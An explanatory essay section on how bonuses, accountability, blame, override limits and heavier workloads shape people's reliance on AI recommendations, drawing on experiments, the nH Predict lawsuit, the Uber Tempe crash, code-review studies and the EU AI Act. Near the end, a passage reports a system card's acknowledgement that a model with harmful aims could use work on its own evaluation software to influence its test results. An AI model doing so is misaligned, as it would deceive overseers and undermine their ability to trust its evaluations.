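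The penalty also depends on who is judging. The Lowdown Blog's *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers* (2025) reports that in the hiring task, managers who often used AI preferred candidates who used it too, and the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026), which examines how people react to colleagues whose work improves with AI, argues that using AI will reveal less about a person as it becomes standard practice.

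The wish to fit in could then push the other way. In an office where everyone pays whatever the invoice software recommends, the clerk who keeps phoning suppliers stands out. In Almog's model, if looking modern were worth 10 points of accuracy to her, *λ* would be −0.10, and with an AI that is right 85% of the time she would switch to its answer whenever she was less than 95% sure of her own. She would give up answers she was 90% sure of for advice that was less likely to be right, and her accuracy would fall, as it does when she is embarrassed to use the AI.

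## Stakes, accountability and blame

The clerk's manager wants her to catch more of the invoice software's mistakes. He could pay her a bonus for each correct decision, or tell her on Friday morning that she will have to explain her decisions to him on Monday. He could also say nothing until a bad payment comes to light, then ask who approved it.

All of these raise the stakes for her, but they encourage different things. A bonus rewards accuracy, however she achieves it. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to somebody, so it rewards decisions that she can defend. Blame comes after something has gone wrong, and only for mistakes that somebody notices. (Almog's freelancers, who took less advice when an evaluator could see them taking it, were responding to a mild form of accountability.)

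Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, people should check more when the stakes are higher, but higher stakes don't make a check more likely to catch an error.

### Money for right answers

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with the verdict of an AI system that was right on half of them. On eight reviews, a correct answer earned 50 cents. On another eight, the reward was the same but a wrong answer cost 80 cents. On the remaining eight, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds.

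The penalty was a real threat because people working alone get about 55% of these reviews right, and at that rate a participant would lose 8.5 cents per review on average. A guaranteed minimum wage limited the loss. When mistakes cost money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The effect on how they used the advice depended on what came with it. A third of the participants saw only the verdict, another third also saw which words had influenced it, and the rest read an explanation written by ChatGPT. Compared with the simple bonus, the two kinds of pressure had these effects:

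| | Mistakes cost money | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Right advice: little change. Wrong advice: followed more | Right advice: little change. Wrong advice: followed more |
| Highlighted words | Right advice: followed more. Wrong advice: no change | Right advice: followed less. Wrong advice: followed more |
| Written explanation | Right advice: followed less. Wrong advice: followed more | Right advice: followed less. Wrong advice: followed more |

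Pressure can help or harm AI-assisted decisions, depending on the explanation, according to the current version of the paper. The first version's conclusion was that pressure improves them. Only participants who saw highlighted words used the AI's advice better when mistakes cost them money. The written explanations may have done harm because they contained no real evidence. ChatGPT could write one for either verdict, so a worried participant who read it closely learned nothing about whether the verdict was right.

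Haduong and Smith think the time limit made people rely more on the AI. That doesn't fit the results for people who saw explanations, who followed wrong advice more but right advice less, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. They also took only about 20 seconds per review when they had 30.

These differences are uncertain, especially the small ones for money, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts under each kind of pressure and would have started with the right answer on about two of them. In the statistical models, pressure was associated with more switching to wrong advice but had no clear effect on switching to right advice.

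Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, used both a story and money to raise the stakes. Participants looked at X-rays of virtual animals made of blocks and decided which had an invented bone disease. One group of 28 learned that the disease was life-threatening, that treatment was invasive, and that a misdiagnosed animal would suffer severe distress. They could earn up to £4.50 for high accuracy. The other 24 participants learned that the disease was mild and could earn up to £1.50. Everyone diagnosed 40 animals alone and then the same 40 with an AI system that was right on 28 of them.

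The high-stakes group took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. That difference was modest but statistically significant. Two other measures of reliance did not differ significantly, though one came close (*p* = .054).

The bonus gave the high-stakes group more reason to override the AI. Accepting every diagnosis would have given participants an accuracy of 70%, enough for part of the bonus in the low-stakes group, where it started at 60%, but not in the high-stakes group, where it started at 75%. Yet the high-stakes group overrode the AI less successfully. The story may have made them doubt themselves, as anxiety seems to do, or the result may be chance in a sample of 52. The experiment also can't show whether the story, the bonus or the on-screen reminders of both mattered, because they all changed together.

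Other experiments have found that raising the stakes can reduce over-reliance. Johnson cites a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence of this. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people who received pay and feedback overrode wrong advice about twice as often as people who received neither.

The results may conflict because mazes and logic puzzles are easier to check. Anyone who traces a route through a maze can see whether it reaches the exit. Fake hotel reviews look much like real ones, and the animals' symptoms are hard to judge even after a tutorial. People who care more about the answer will look harder in both cases, but looking harder reliably reveals the mistake only in the mazes and puzzles. This explanation is a guess from comparing four quite different experiments, although the checking rule predicts it. If it is right, a bonus would help the clerk more if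 she could phone the supplier than if she had only the invoice.

### Having to explain yourself

The clerk's manager might hold her accountable for how many frauds she let through, how quickly she cleared the queue, or whether she followed the procedure. If she expects to be asked about the queue, she has good reason to hurry and accept whatever the software recommends.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested several kinds of accountability in a simulated flight task, which Skitka also used to compare pairs with individuals. Students made fewer automation-bias errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but other kinds of accountability did not help. Errors were common in another experiment with this task. Skitka reports that students working alone followed an average of 3.92 of the automated aid's six wrong instructions, and 23.1%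 followed all six.

So accountability seems to direct effort towards what people expect to have to justify, which can leave less for everything else. A company that holds the clerk accountable only for speed shouldn't expect that to make her more careful.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. The evidence is weak because each of the four conditions had only about 13 students.

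Accountability imposed by an experimenter helped professionals less. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could miss a problem or follow a wrong cue. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) likewise found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

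Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight may add very little. A student who expected nobody to ask about her performance could change more. The finding about felt accountability is harder to interpret because Mosier and colleagues discovered it by searching the data afterwards. It may only mean that careful pilots check their instruments and also feel responsible for the result. If so, persuading a careless pilot to feel responsible might not change how he flies.

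Reminding people of their responsibility also failed to make them check more thoroughly in an experiment on hiring. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system that summarised and ranked them. Some were given general information about the system, some were told it could make errors, and some were told they were responsible for the decision. Those told about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly than those given general information, but those told about their responsibility did not. More thorough checking was correlated with choosing more suitable applicants.

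Skitka's crews also benefited from learning how automation errors arise, but it is unclear whether ordering them to verify helped. A warning about errors gives people a reason to expect that checking will find something, while telling them they are responsible does not. Being told they are responsible is also a weaker motive to check than knowing that somebody will ask them to explain a particular choice.

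The law often relies on holding someone responsible to make human review work. Kupfer and colleagues point out that European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can satisfy the wording by naming an employee who approves each decision, but their experiment suggests that being named won't make the employee check the decisions.

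Responsibility can make people worse at using advice. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. But the managers described what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

### When agreement is the safe choice

Accountability works best if the person asking for an explanation cares about accuracy. Suppose the clerk's manager mostly cares about whether she went against the software. If she pays a fraudulent invoice that it recommended paying, he grumbles, because anyone might have trusted it. If she holds a legitimate one that it recommended paying, he wants to know why she thought she knew better. In points of blame, her choices look like this:

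| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 0 | 2 |
| She overrides it | 6 | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the software is right about this invoice, given everything she has seen. Following it brings her 2(1 − *q*) points of blame on average, and overriding it brings 6*q*. If *F* is the blame for following a wrong recommendation and *O* the blame for overriding a right one, she protects herself by following whenever

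$$q > \frac{F}{F + O}$$

With the figures in the table, she should pay whenever *q* is above 25%. This means she should pay an invoice she thinks is probably fraudulent, as long as she is less than 75% sure that it is.

The company's interests are very different. If a bad payment costs $1,000 and a needless hold costs $50, the same formula gives 1,000/1,050, so the company wants her to pay only when *q* is above about 95%. If she thinks an invoice is 60% likely to be legitimate, paying it costs the company $400 on average and holding it costs $30, but she gets an average of 0.8 points of blame for paying and 3.6 for holding.

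This is defensive agreement, in which a person accepts an output because it is the easiest decision to defend. She need not trust the software, and she may even see that something is wrong with the invoice.

Strong evidence against the software can still make overriding it the safer choice. Even if her manager punishes mistaken overrides three times as harshly as mistaken agreement, she should override when she is 90% sure that the software is wrong. Agreement is always safe only if *F* is zero, that is, if "the system recommended it" always works as an excuse.

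*F* can fall close to zero without anyone intending it. A supplier whose payment is late will phone the next day, but frauds may take months to surface, and some never do. If the company discovers only half of its bad payments, the average blame for following a wrong recommendation falls from 2 points to 1, and the clerk's threshold falls from 25% to about 14%. She also gets no credit for most of the frauds she stops, because a stopped payment looks like an ordinary delay.

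Defensive agreement first makes people readier to accept outputs, but it can also make them worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A check is useful to her only if it could change her decision. If almost nothing she could learn from a phone call would bring *q* below 14%, she has no selfish reason to call. After a year without calling, she may no longer be able to tell which invoices look wrong.

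Training would do little about this, because the clerk is responding sensibly to her manager. He could blame her less for overrides she made for good reasons, or more for approvals she made without good reasons. An employer that sets a target for agreement with an algorithm does the opposite. But if the blame for approvals were too severe, such as dismissal for paying any fraudulent invoice, the clerk's safe choice would be to hold nearly everything.

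### What jurors think of doctors who disagree

This problem is more serious for doctors, because harmed patients can sue. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that if AI becomes part of the standard of care, ignoring it could become risky, which would pressure doctors to defer to it. Whether agreeing with the AI is safer for the doctor depends on which mistake courts would punish more.

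*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version, so the AI was wrong if the doctor had followed it and right if the doctor had rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

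Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. Higher ratings mean that the doctor seemed more reasonable and less liable:

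| | Followed wrong standard advice | Overrode right standard advice | Followed wrong unusual advice | Overrode right unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper gives one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07 on the seven-point scale, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

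When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups judged the doctor more harshly for overriding it, which makes agreeing with the AI safe. But a doctor who overrides standard advice also gives an unusual treatment, so this comparison mixes two effects. Averaging the 2020 figures separates them. Agreeing with the AI gained the doctor 1.22 points, and giving the standard treatment gained 0.68.

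The same calculation for American adults in 2023 gives 0.42 for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same, but the advantage of agreeing is only about a third as large. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The later experiment worded its question differently and told participants to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit, so the difference in results may overstate the change in attitudes. The 2020 analysis also excluded people who failed comprehension checks, which affected the groups unevenly and left 401 people in one and 284 in another, although Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold with everyone included.

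We can apply the payoff formula to these ratings by treating the distance below 7 as the doctor's blame. This is crude, since a rating is not a verdict or a sum of money. For standard advice in 2020, *F* is 1.23 and *O* is 3.13, so a doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would follow the AI whenever she thought it at least 28% likely to be right. With the 2023 American ratings, the threshold is 41%. If both mistakes would hurt the patient equally, the patient would want a threshold of 50%. Jurors like those in 2023 would therefore lead this doctor to act against the patient's interest only when she thought the AI was between 41% and 50% likely to be right.

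Doctors face less pressure to agree with an AI when it recommends something unusual. American adults in 2020 still judged the doctor who overrode such advice slightly more harshly, but none of the later groups showed a significant difference. German adults were the only group to rate overriding above following, at 4.94 against 4.80, and that gap could easily be due to chance. So these ratings show no clear case in which the public prefers a doctor to override an AI. The public does prefer standard treatment, but when the advice is unusual, that preference only cancels most of the advantage of agreeing. Some legal scholars had expected a stronger effect, warning that the law's preference for standard care would discourage doctors from following unusual advice.

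In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in the medical journal *NEJM AI* an experiment in which mock jurors judged radiologists sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both cases, so this experiment isolates the penalty for disagreeing with a machine better than the chemotherapy experiments do. Jurors were more lenient when they were told how often the AI made errors. That is reasonable, because a flag is much weaker evidence of an abnormality if half of the AI's flags are false alarms.

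All these experiments measure what people think of a doctor in a short written story. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before a verdict. The stories also assume that the patient was harmed, but a doctor's risk of being sued depends first on whether harm occurs. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident that the advice is dangerous should still reject it.

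The experiments also don't show what doctors do. Jurors' attitudes would lead doctors to agree defensively with AI advice only if doctors knew about those attitudes and cared enough to change their decisions. A doctor who has read only the legal scholars' warnings might override unusual advice to protect herself, even though jurors would not reward her for it. The clinicians who treated Mastrianni's simulated emergency patients certainly weren't deferring, since they left most of the good advice unused, but they faced no risk of being sued.

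*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. A written reason would make a careful override easier to defend and an unthinking approval harder to excuse. But the advice works only if doctors have to explain acceptances as fully as overrides, because a doctor who has to write a paragraph for every override and can accept with one click has a new reason to agree.

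## Production targets, workload and cost cutting

An employer can change how often its staff accept AI outputs without changing their opinion of the AI. If the accounts clerk has to write a paragraph each time she holds a payment, she will hold fewer. The company would get a similar result by doubling her queue, limiting how often she may override the invoice software, or moving the colleague who countersigns large payments to another department.

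Managers usually make such changes to save money or get more work done, and may not consider how they affect people's reliance on AI. The best evidence on these effects comes from real workplaces rather than laboratory tasks. But much of it comes from lawsuits, journalism and accident investigations, which had no control groups, so it is important to distinguish findings from allegations and denials.

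### A limit on disagreement

Suppose the clerk's manager tells her to override the software on no more than 5 of every 100 invoices. In the earlier example, 20 of the software's 100 recommendations were wrong. Even if she identified all 20, she would have to let 15 of those payments through. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the whole loss is reliance loss because she accepts too many recommendations overall, so training her to spot bad invoices would not help.

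The best-known real case involves naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. In 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, described internal documents in which the company set a target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the days the software predicted. According to *Denied by AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry about their series, employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or face dismissal. The claim about dismissal comes from former employees who spoke to the reporters.

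A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgment. If a case manager has 100 patients and the software predicts 17 days for each, she can exceed the 1,700-day total by only 17 days. She could let one patient stay twice as long as predicted, or give 17 patients an extra day each. After that, she can keep one patient longer only by discharging another earlier than predicted.

The target applied to stays overall, so if the predictions were right on average, long and short stays would roughly cancel out and the target could be harmless. But a case manager whose patients happen to be sicker than the software estimates would have no short stays to offset the long ones. The target would then push her to end care that she thinks a patient still needs, however little she trusts the software.

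The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes the case as a proposed class action over the alleged use of nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. According to The Hospitalist, the plaintiffs also allege that the company requires employees to follow the predictions strictly and disciplines those who don't.

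UnitedHealth rejects this. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the lawsuit "has no merit" and that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

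The denial and STAT's reporting could both be literally true. A person might have made every formal decision by applying Medicare's criteria, while a target discouraged that person from deviating far from the tool's estimate. To tell whether the tool was only a guide, we would need to know what happened to employees who deviated from its estimates.

Company records might resolve that question. In March 2026 the court fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines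 for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the rule that customers can't sue over prices a regulator has approved, as *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. None of these steps settles whether the allegations are true.

The plaintiffs also claim that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be lower, because only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. But a company that looked only at the low appeal rate could wrongly conclude that its staff were making good decisions.

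### Permission to disagree

An employer can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm by making them ask for permission. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-abuse hotline workers decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores each family's risk. Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override the algorithm.

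Suppose the clerk needed 15 minutes to get such approval, costing the company $15. A bad payment would cost the company $1,000 and a needless hold $50, so the approval should hardly affect her decisions. The company would want her to pay an invoice only when she was more than 94% sure of it, compared with 95% if holding it needed no approval. But she won't lose the $1,000 herself, and she has sixty invoices to clear, so the 15 minutes could easily matter more to her than to the company.

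Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the Allegheny workers. They found that organisational pressures and incentives, including pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, affected how much workers relied on its scores. So did workers' knowledge of a family's circumstances and their beliefs about the tool's limitations. The findings are about how workers understood their own decisions, and don't show how many children's cases would have gone differently without the pressure.

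For a time, a technical fault caused the same county's tool to display some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. So the approval rule didn't stop workers from telling good recommendations from bad ones, though they might have caught more errors without it.

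A rule like this can also be sensible. Most overrides in the face-matching experiment were mistakes, so making participants justify each one might have improved their accuracy. A permission rule helps if the overrides it prevents are worse than the recommendations they would have replaced, and an employer can't tell that by counting overrides.

Some nurses describe a similar arrangement for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals use algorithms to detect early. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, The Wall Street Journal, 2023) recounts the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, as she described it. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she thought the patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count that might have triggered it. The hospital's rules called for a blood test. Beebe could override the alert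 with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the blood.

Beebe is one nurse describing one alert. A hospital could also defend the rule, because an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than untreated sepsis. If missing a case were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test, nurses should follow any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being right. But a threat of discipline gives a nurse a reason to follow an alert even when she has good evidence that it is less likely than that to be right.

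### The second operator

Companies can also save money, or get more done with the same staff, by giving one person the work of two. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

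Each of Uber's test cars used to carry two employees. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

About five months later, the operator of the Tempe car streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent but held off braking for a second. Uber had designed in this delay in case the danger was a false alarm or the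 operator took control. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures to prevent complacency contributed to the crash. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a layer of protection.

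These findings are official, but the one about the second operator is a judgment about what might have happened, because nobody compared similar cars with one operator and two. Adding a second person made no clear difference in Skitka's flight simulator, and a second Uber employee, who would have had a laptop to look at, might also have missed the pedestrian.

A second person could have helped even without seeing the pedestrian. The NTSB suggests that a passenger also reminds the operator of her responsibilities. Most people would find it hard to watch a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague who knew that using a phone was grounds for dismissal. In Skitka's experiment, the second person could only help watch for problems, because the pilots had no phones to distract them.

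Uber had weakened other safeguards too. It had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Operators worked in pairs for part of that period and alone for the rest, so the total doesn't show whether working alone made phone use more common.

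Removing several safeguards can increase the risk much more than removing any one of them. Suppose an operator misses 5% of serious hazards, the emergency braking fails to prevent a crash in 20% of those cases, and a second employee also misses the hazard in 30%. If these failures are independent, 0.3% of hazards lead to a crash. With the braking off and the second employee gone, the figure is 5%, nearly 17 times as high. (Failures usually overlap, so the true increase would probably be smaller.)

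Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds and alert the operator and a supervisor. By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, so its later safety record can't show how much the second operator helped.

### Twice the code

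The Uber change left one person with more to watch. In software companies, AI can have the same effect by producing more work for people to check. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

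*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. This comparison covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

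The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these rates imply roughly the following:

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

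Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the table doesn't show that they stopped working carefully. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. It looks as though each person had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review, and most of the extra work went through with a silent approval or no human review.

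A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing to add. But this is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Automated reviewers took over some of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19% to 84%.

The order to double output may have mattered less than the AI tools. A study by He and colleagues found little change in output when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. But the company measured success in merged pull requests, and reviewing a colleague's code doesn't add to the reviewer's own total. An engineer who wanted to meet the target therefore had a reason to approve code quickly and get back to her own work, though the study did not test whether engineers did this.

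Reviewing became lighter across the company, including for code that people wrote themselves, and reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

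*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for those without detectable AI use fell close to the rate for those with it. The share of non-AI pull requests that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%. The share for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI pull requests.

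Light review can also occur without an employer's target. In open-source projects, where many contributors are volunteers, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor, compared with 59.9% of those closed without merging. Changes from contributors who had written little of the project's existing code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were saving their attention for the riskiest changes.

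So a heavier workload goes with lighter review, but none of these studies measures how often reviewers rejected code they should have rejected. Measuring that requires looking at what happened to the code afterwards.

### What flat rates can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that developers merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat.

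Reverts did not visibly rise when the share of pull requests with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, as they should have if those comments had been the main thing keeping badly broken code out of the product. Perhaps reviewers had never caught many faults of that kind, the automated reviewers caught them instead, or the AI wrote better code than people had. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality.

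But a fault has to be noticed before anyone can revert it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Careful reviewers catch 40 of these, and developers later notice and revert half of the other 60, or 30. If hurried reviewers catch only 20, 80 get through. If developers then notice only three in eight of those, because fewer developers have read the code, they still revert 30. The number of reverts is the same, but 50 faults remain in the product instead of 30.

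Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week. They did, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that they were just busier. However, the test could not trace a fix to the code it repaired, and it missed any fix by a colleague. None of these figures would include faults found much later, such as a security hole that goes unnoticed for two years.

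A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of problems. If the number of pull requests triples and the same share is reverted, the company has three times as many changes to undo. Its customers may notice the number of failures more than the rate.

The share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%, whereas we would expect it to fall if reviewers had started approving everything. The increase is hard to interpret. Reviewers may have been rejecting more bad code, or developers may have been abandoning more drafts because AI had made them easy to produce. After allowing for the size of each change, He and colleagues found no difference in merge rates between AI-written changes and others by the same author in the same month.

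To check whether its reviewers were still catching faults, a company could pay experienced developers to re-review a random sample of silently approved changes without a deadline. It could also plant a few known faults, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and remove them before they reached customers. Either method would directly measure how well reviewers tell faulty changes from sound ones, which merge and revert rates don't.

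Checking is even harder when an AI system helps build the tools that test it. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such work to influence its own test results, but did not believe this model had such aims.

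This is a company's account of its own practice, and it contains no evidence that staff accepted a bad fix. But good test scores could not prove that the fixes were sound, because an undetected error in the evaluation software could affect the scores too. Someone would have to check the fixes separately, and the staff were short of time.

### A duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

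These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Knowing about automation bias may help reviewers, since teaching people about an AI's errors helped in Skitka's and Kupfer's experiments. But even a reviewer who knows about it has half as much time for each case when her caseload doubles.

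Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who could lose her job for departing from a prediction by more than 1% arguably lacks the authority to oversee it. "Support" could also be read to include enough time, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

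The Act requires a second reviewer for one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks are important because watching the same screen together did little to help Skitka's pairs.

Green objects to the whole approach. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms by giving a false sense of security. When such an algorithm causes harm, officials and vendors can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error. (Green was writing about the AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before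 lawmakers settled the final text.)

His first claim seems too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. The Allegheny workers did so to some extent when their tool displayed wrong scores. They had information that the tool lacked and could act on it, even if they needed approval. But an employer can take those conditions away, and Green himself points to the most common way of doing so. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule", he said in comments that Hindi (2025) quotes in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

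The Uber crash partly supports his point about blame. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber, even though the NTSB had found fault with both. The operator could have put her phone away, so she is an imperfect example of someone blamed for failing at an impossible task. But the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had left her to do it alone. A reviewer with 15 seconds for each case would be a clearer example, because she might follow every rule and still miss most of the errors, with her name on every approval.

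The final version of the AI Act partly addresses Green's concern, because it places the duties on the companies that build and use these systems rather than on the individual reviewer. The Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer when something goes wrong, but it gives her, or a regulator, grounds to ask whether she had the authority and support to do the job.

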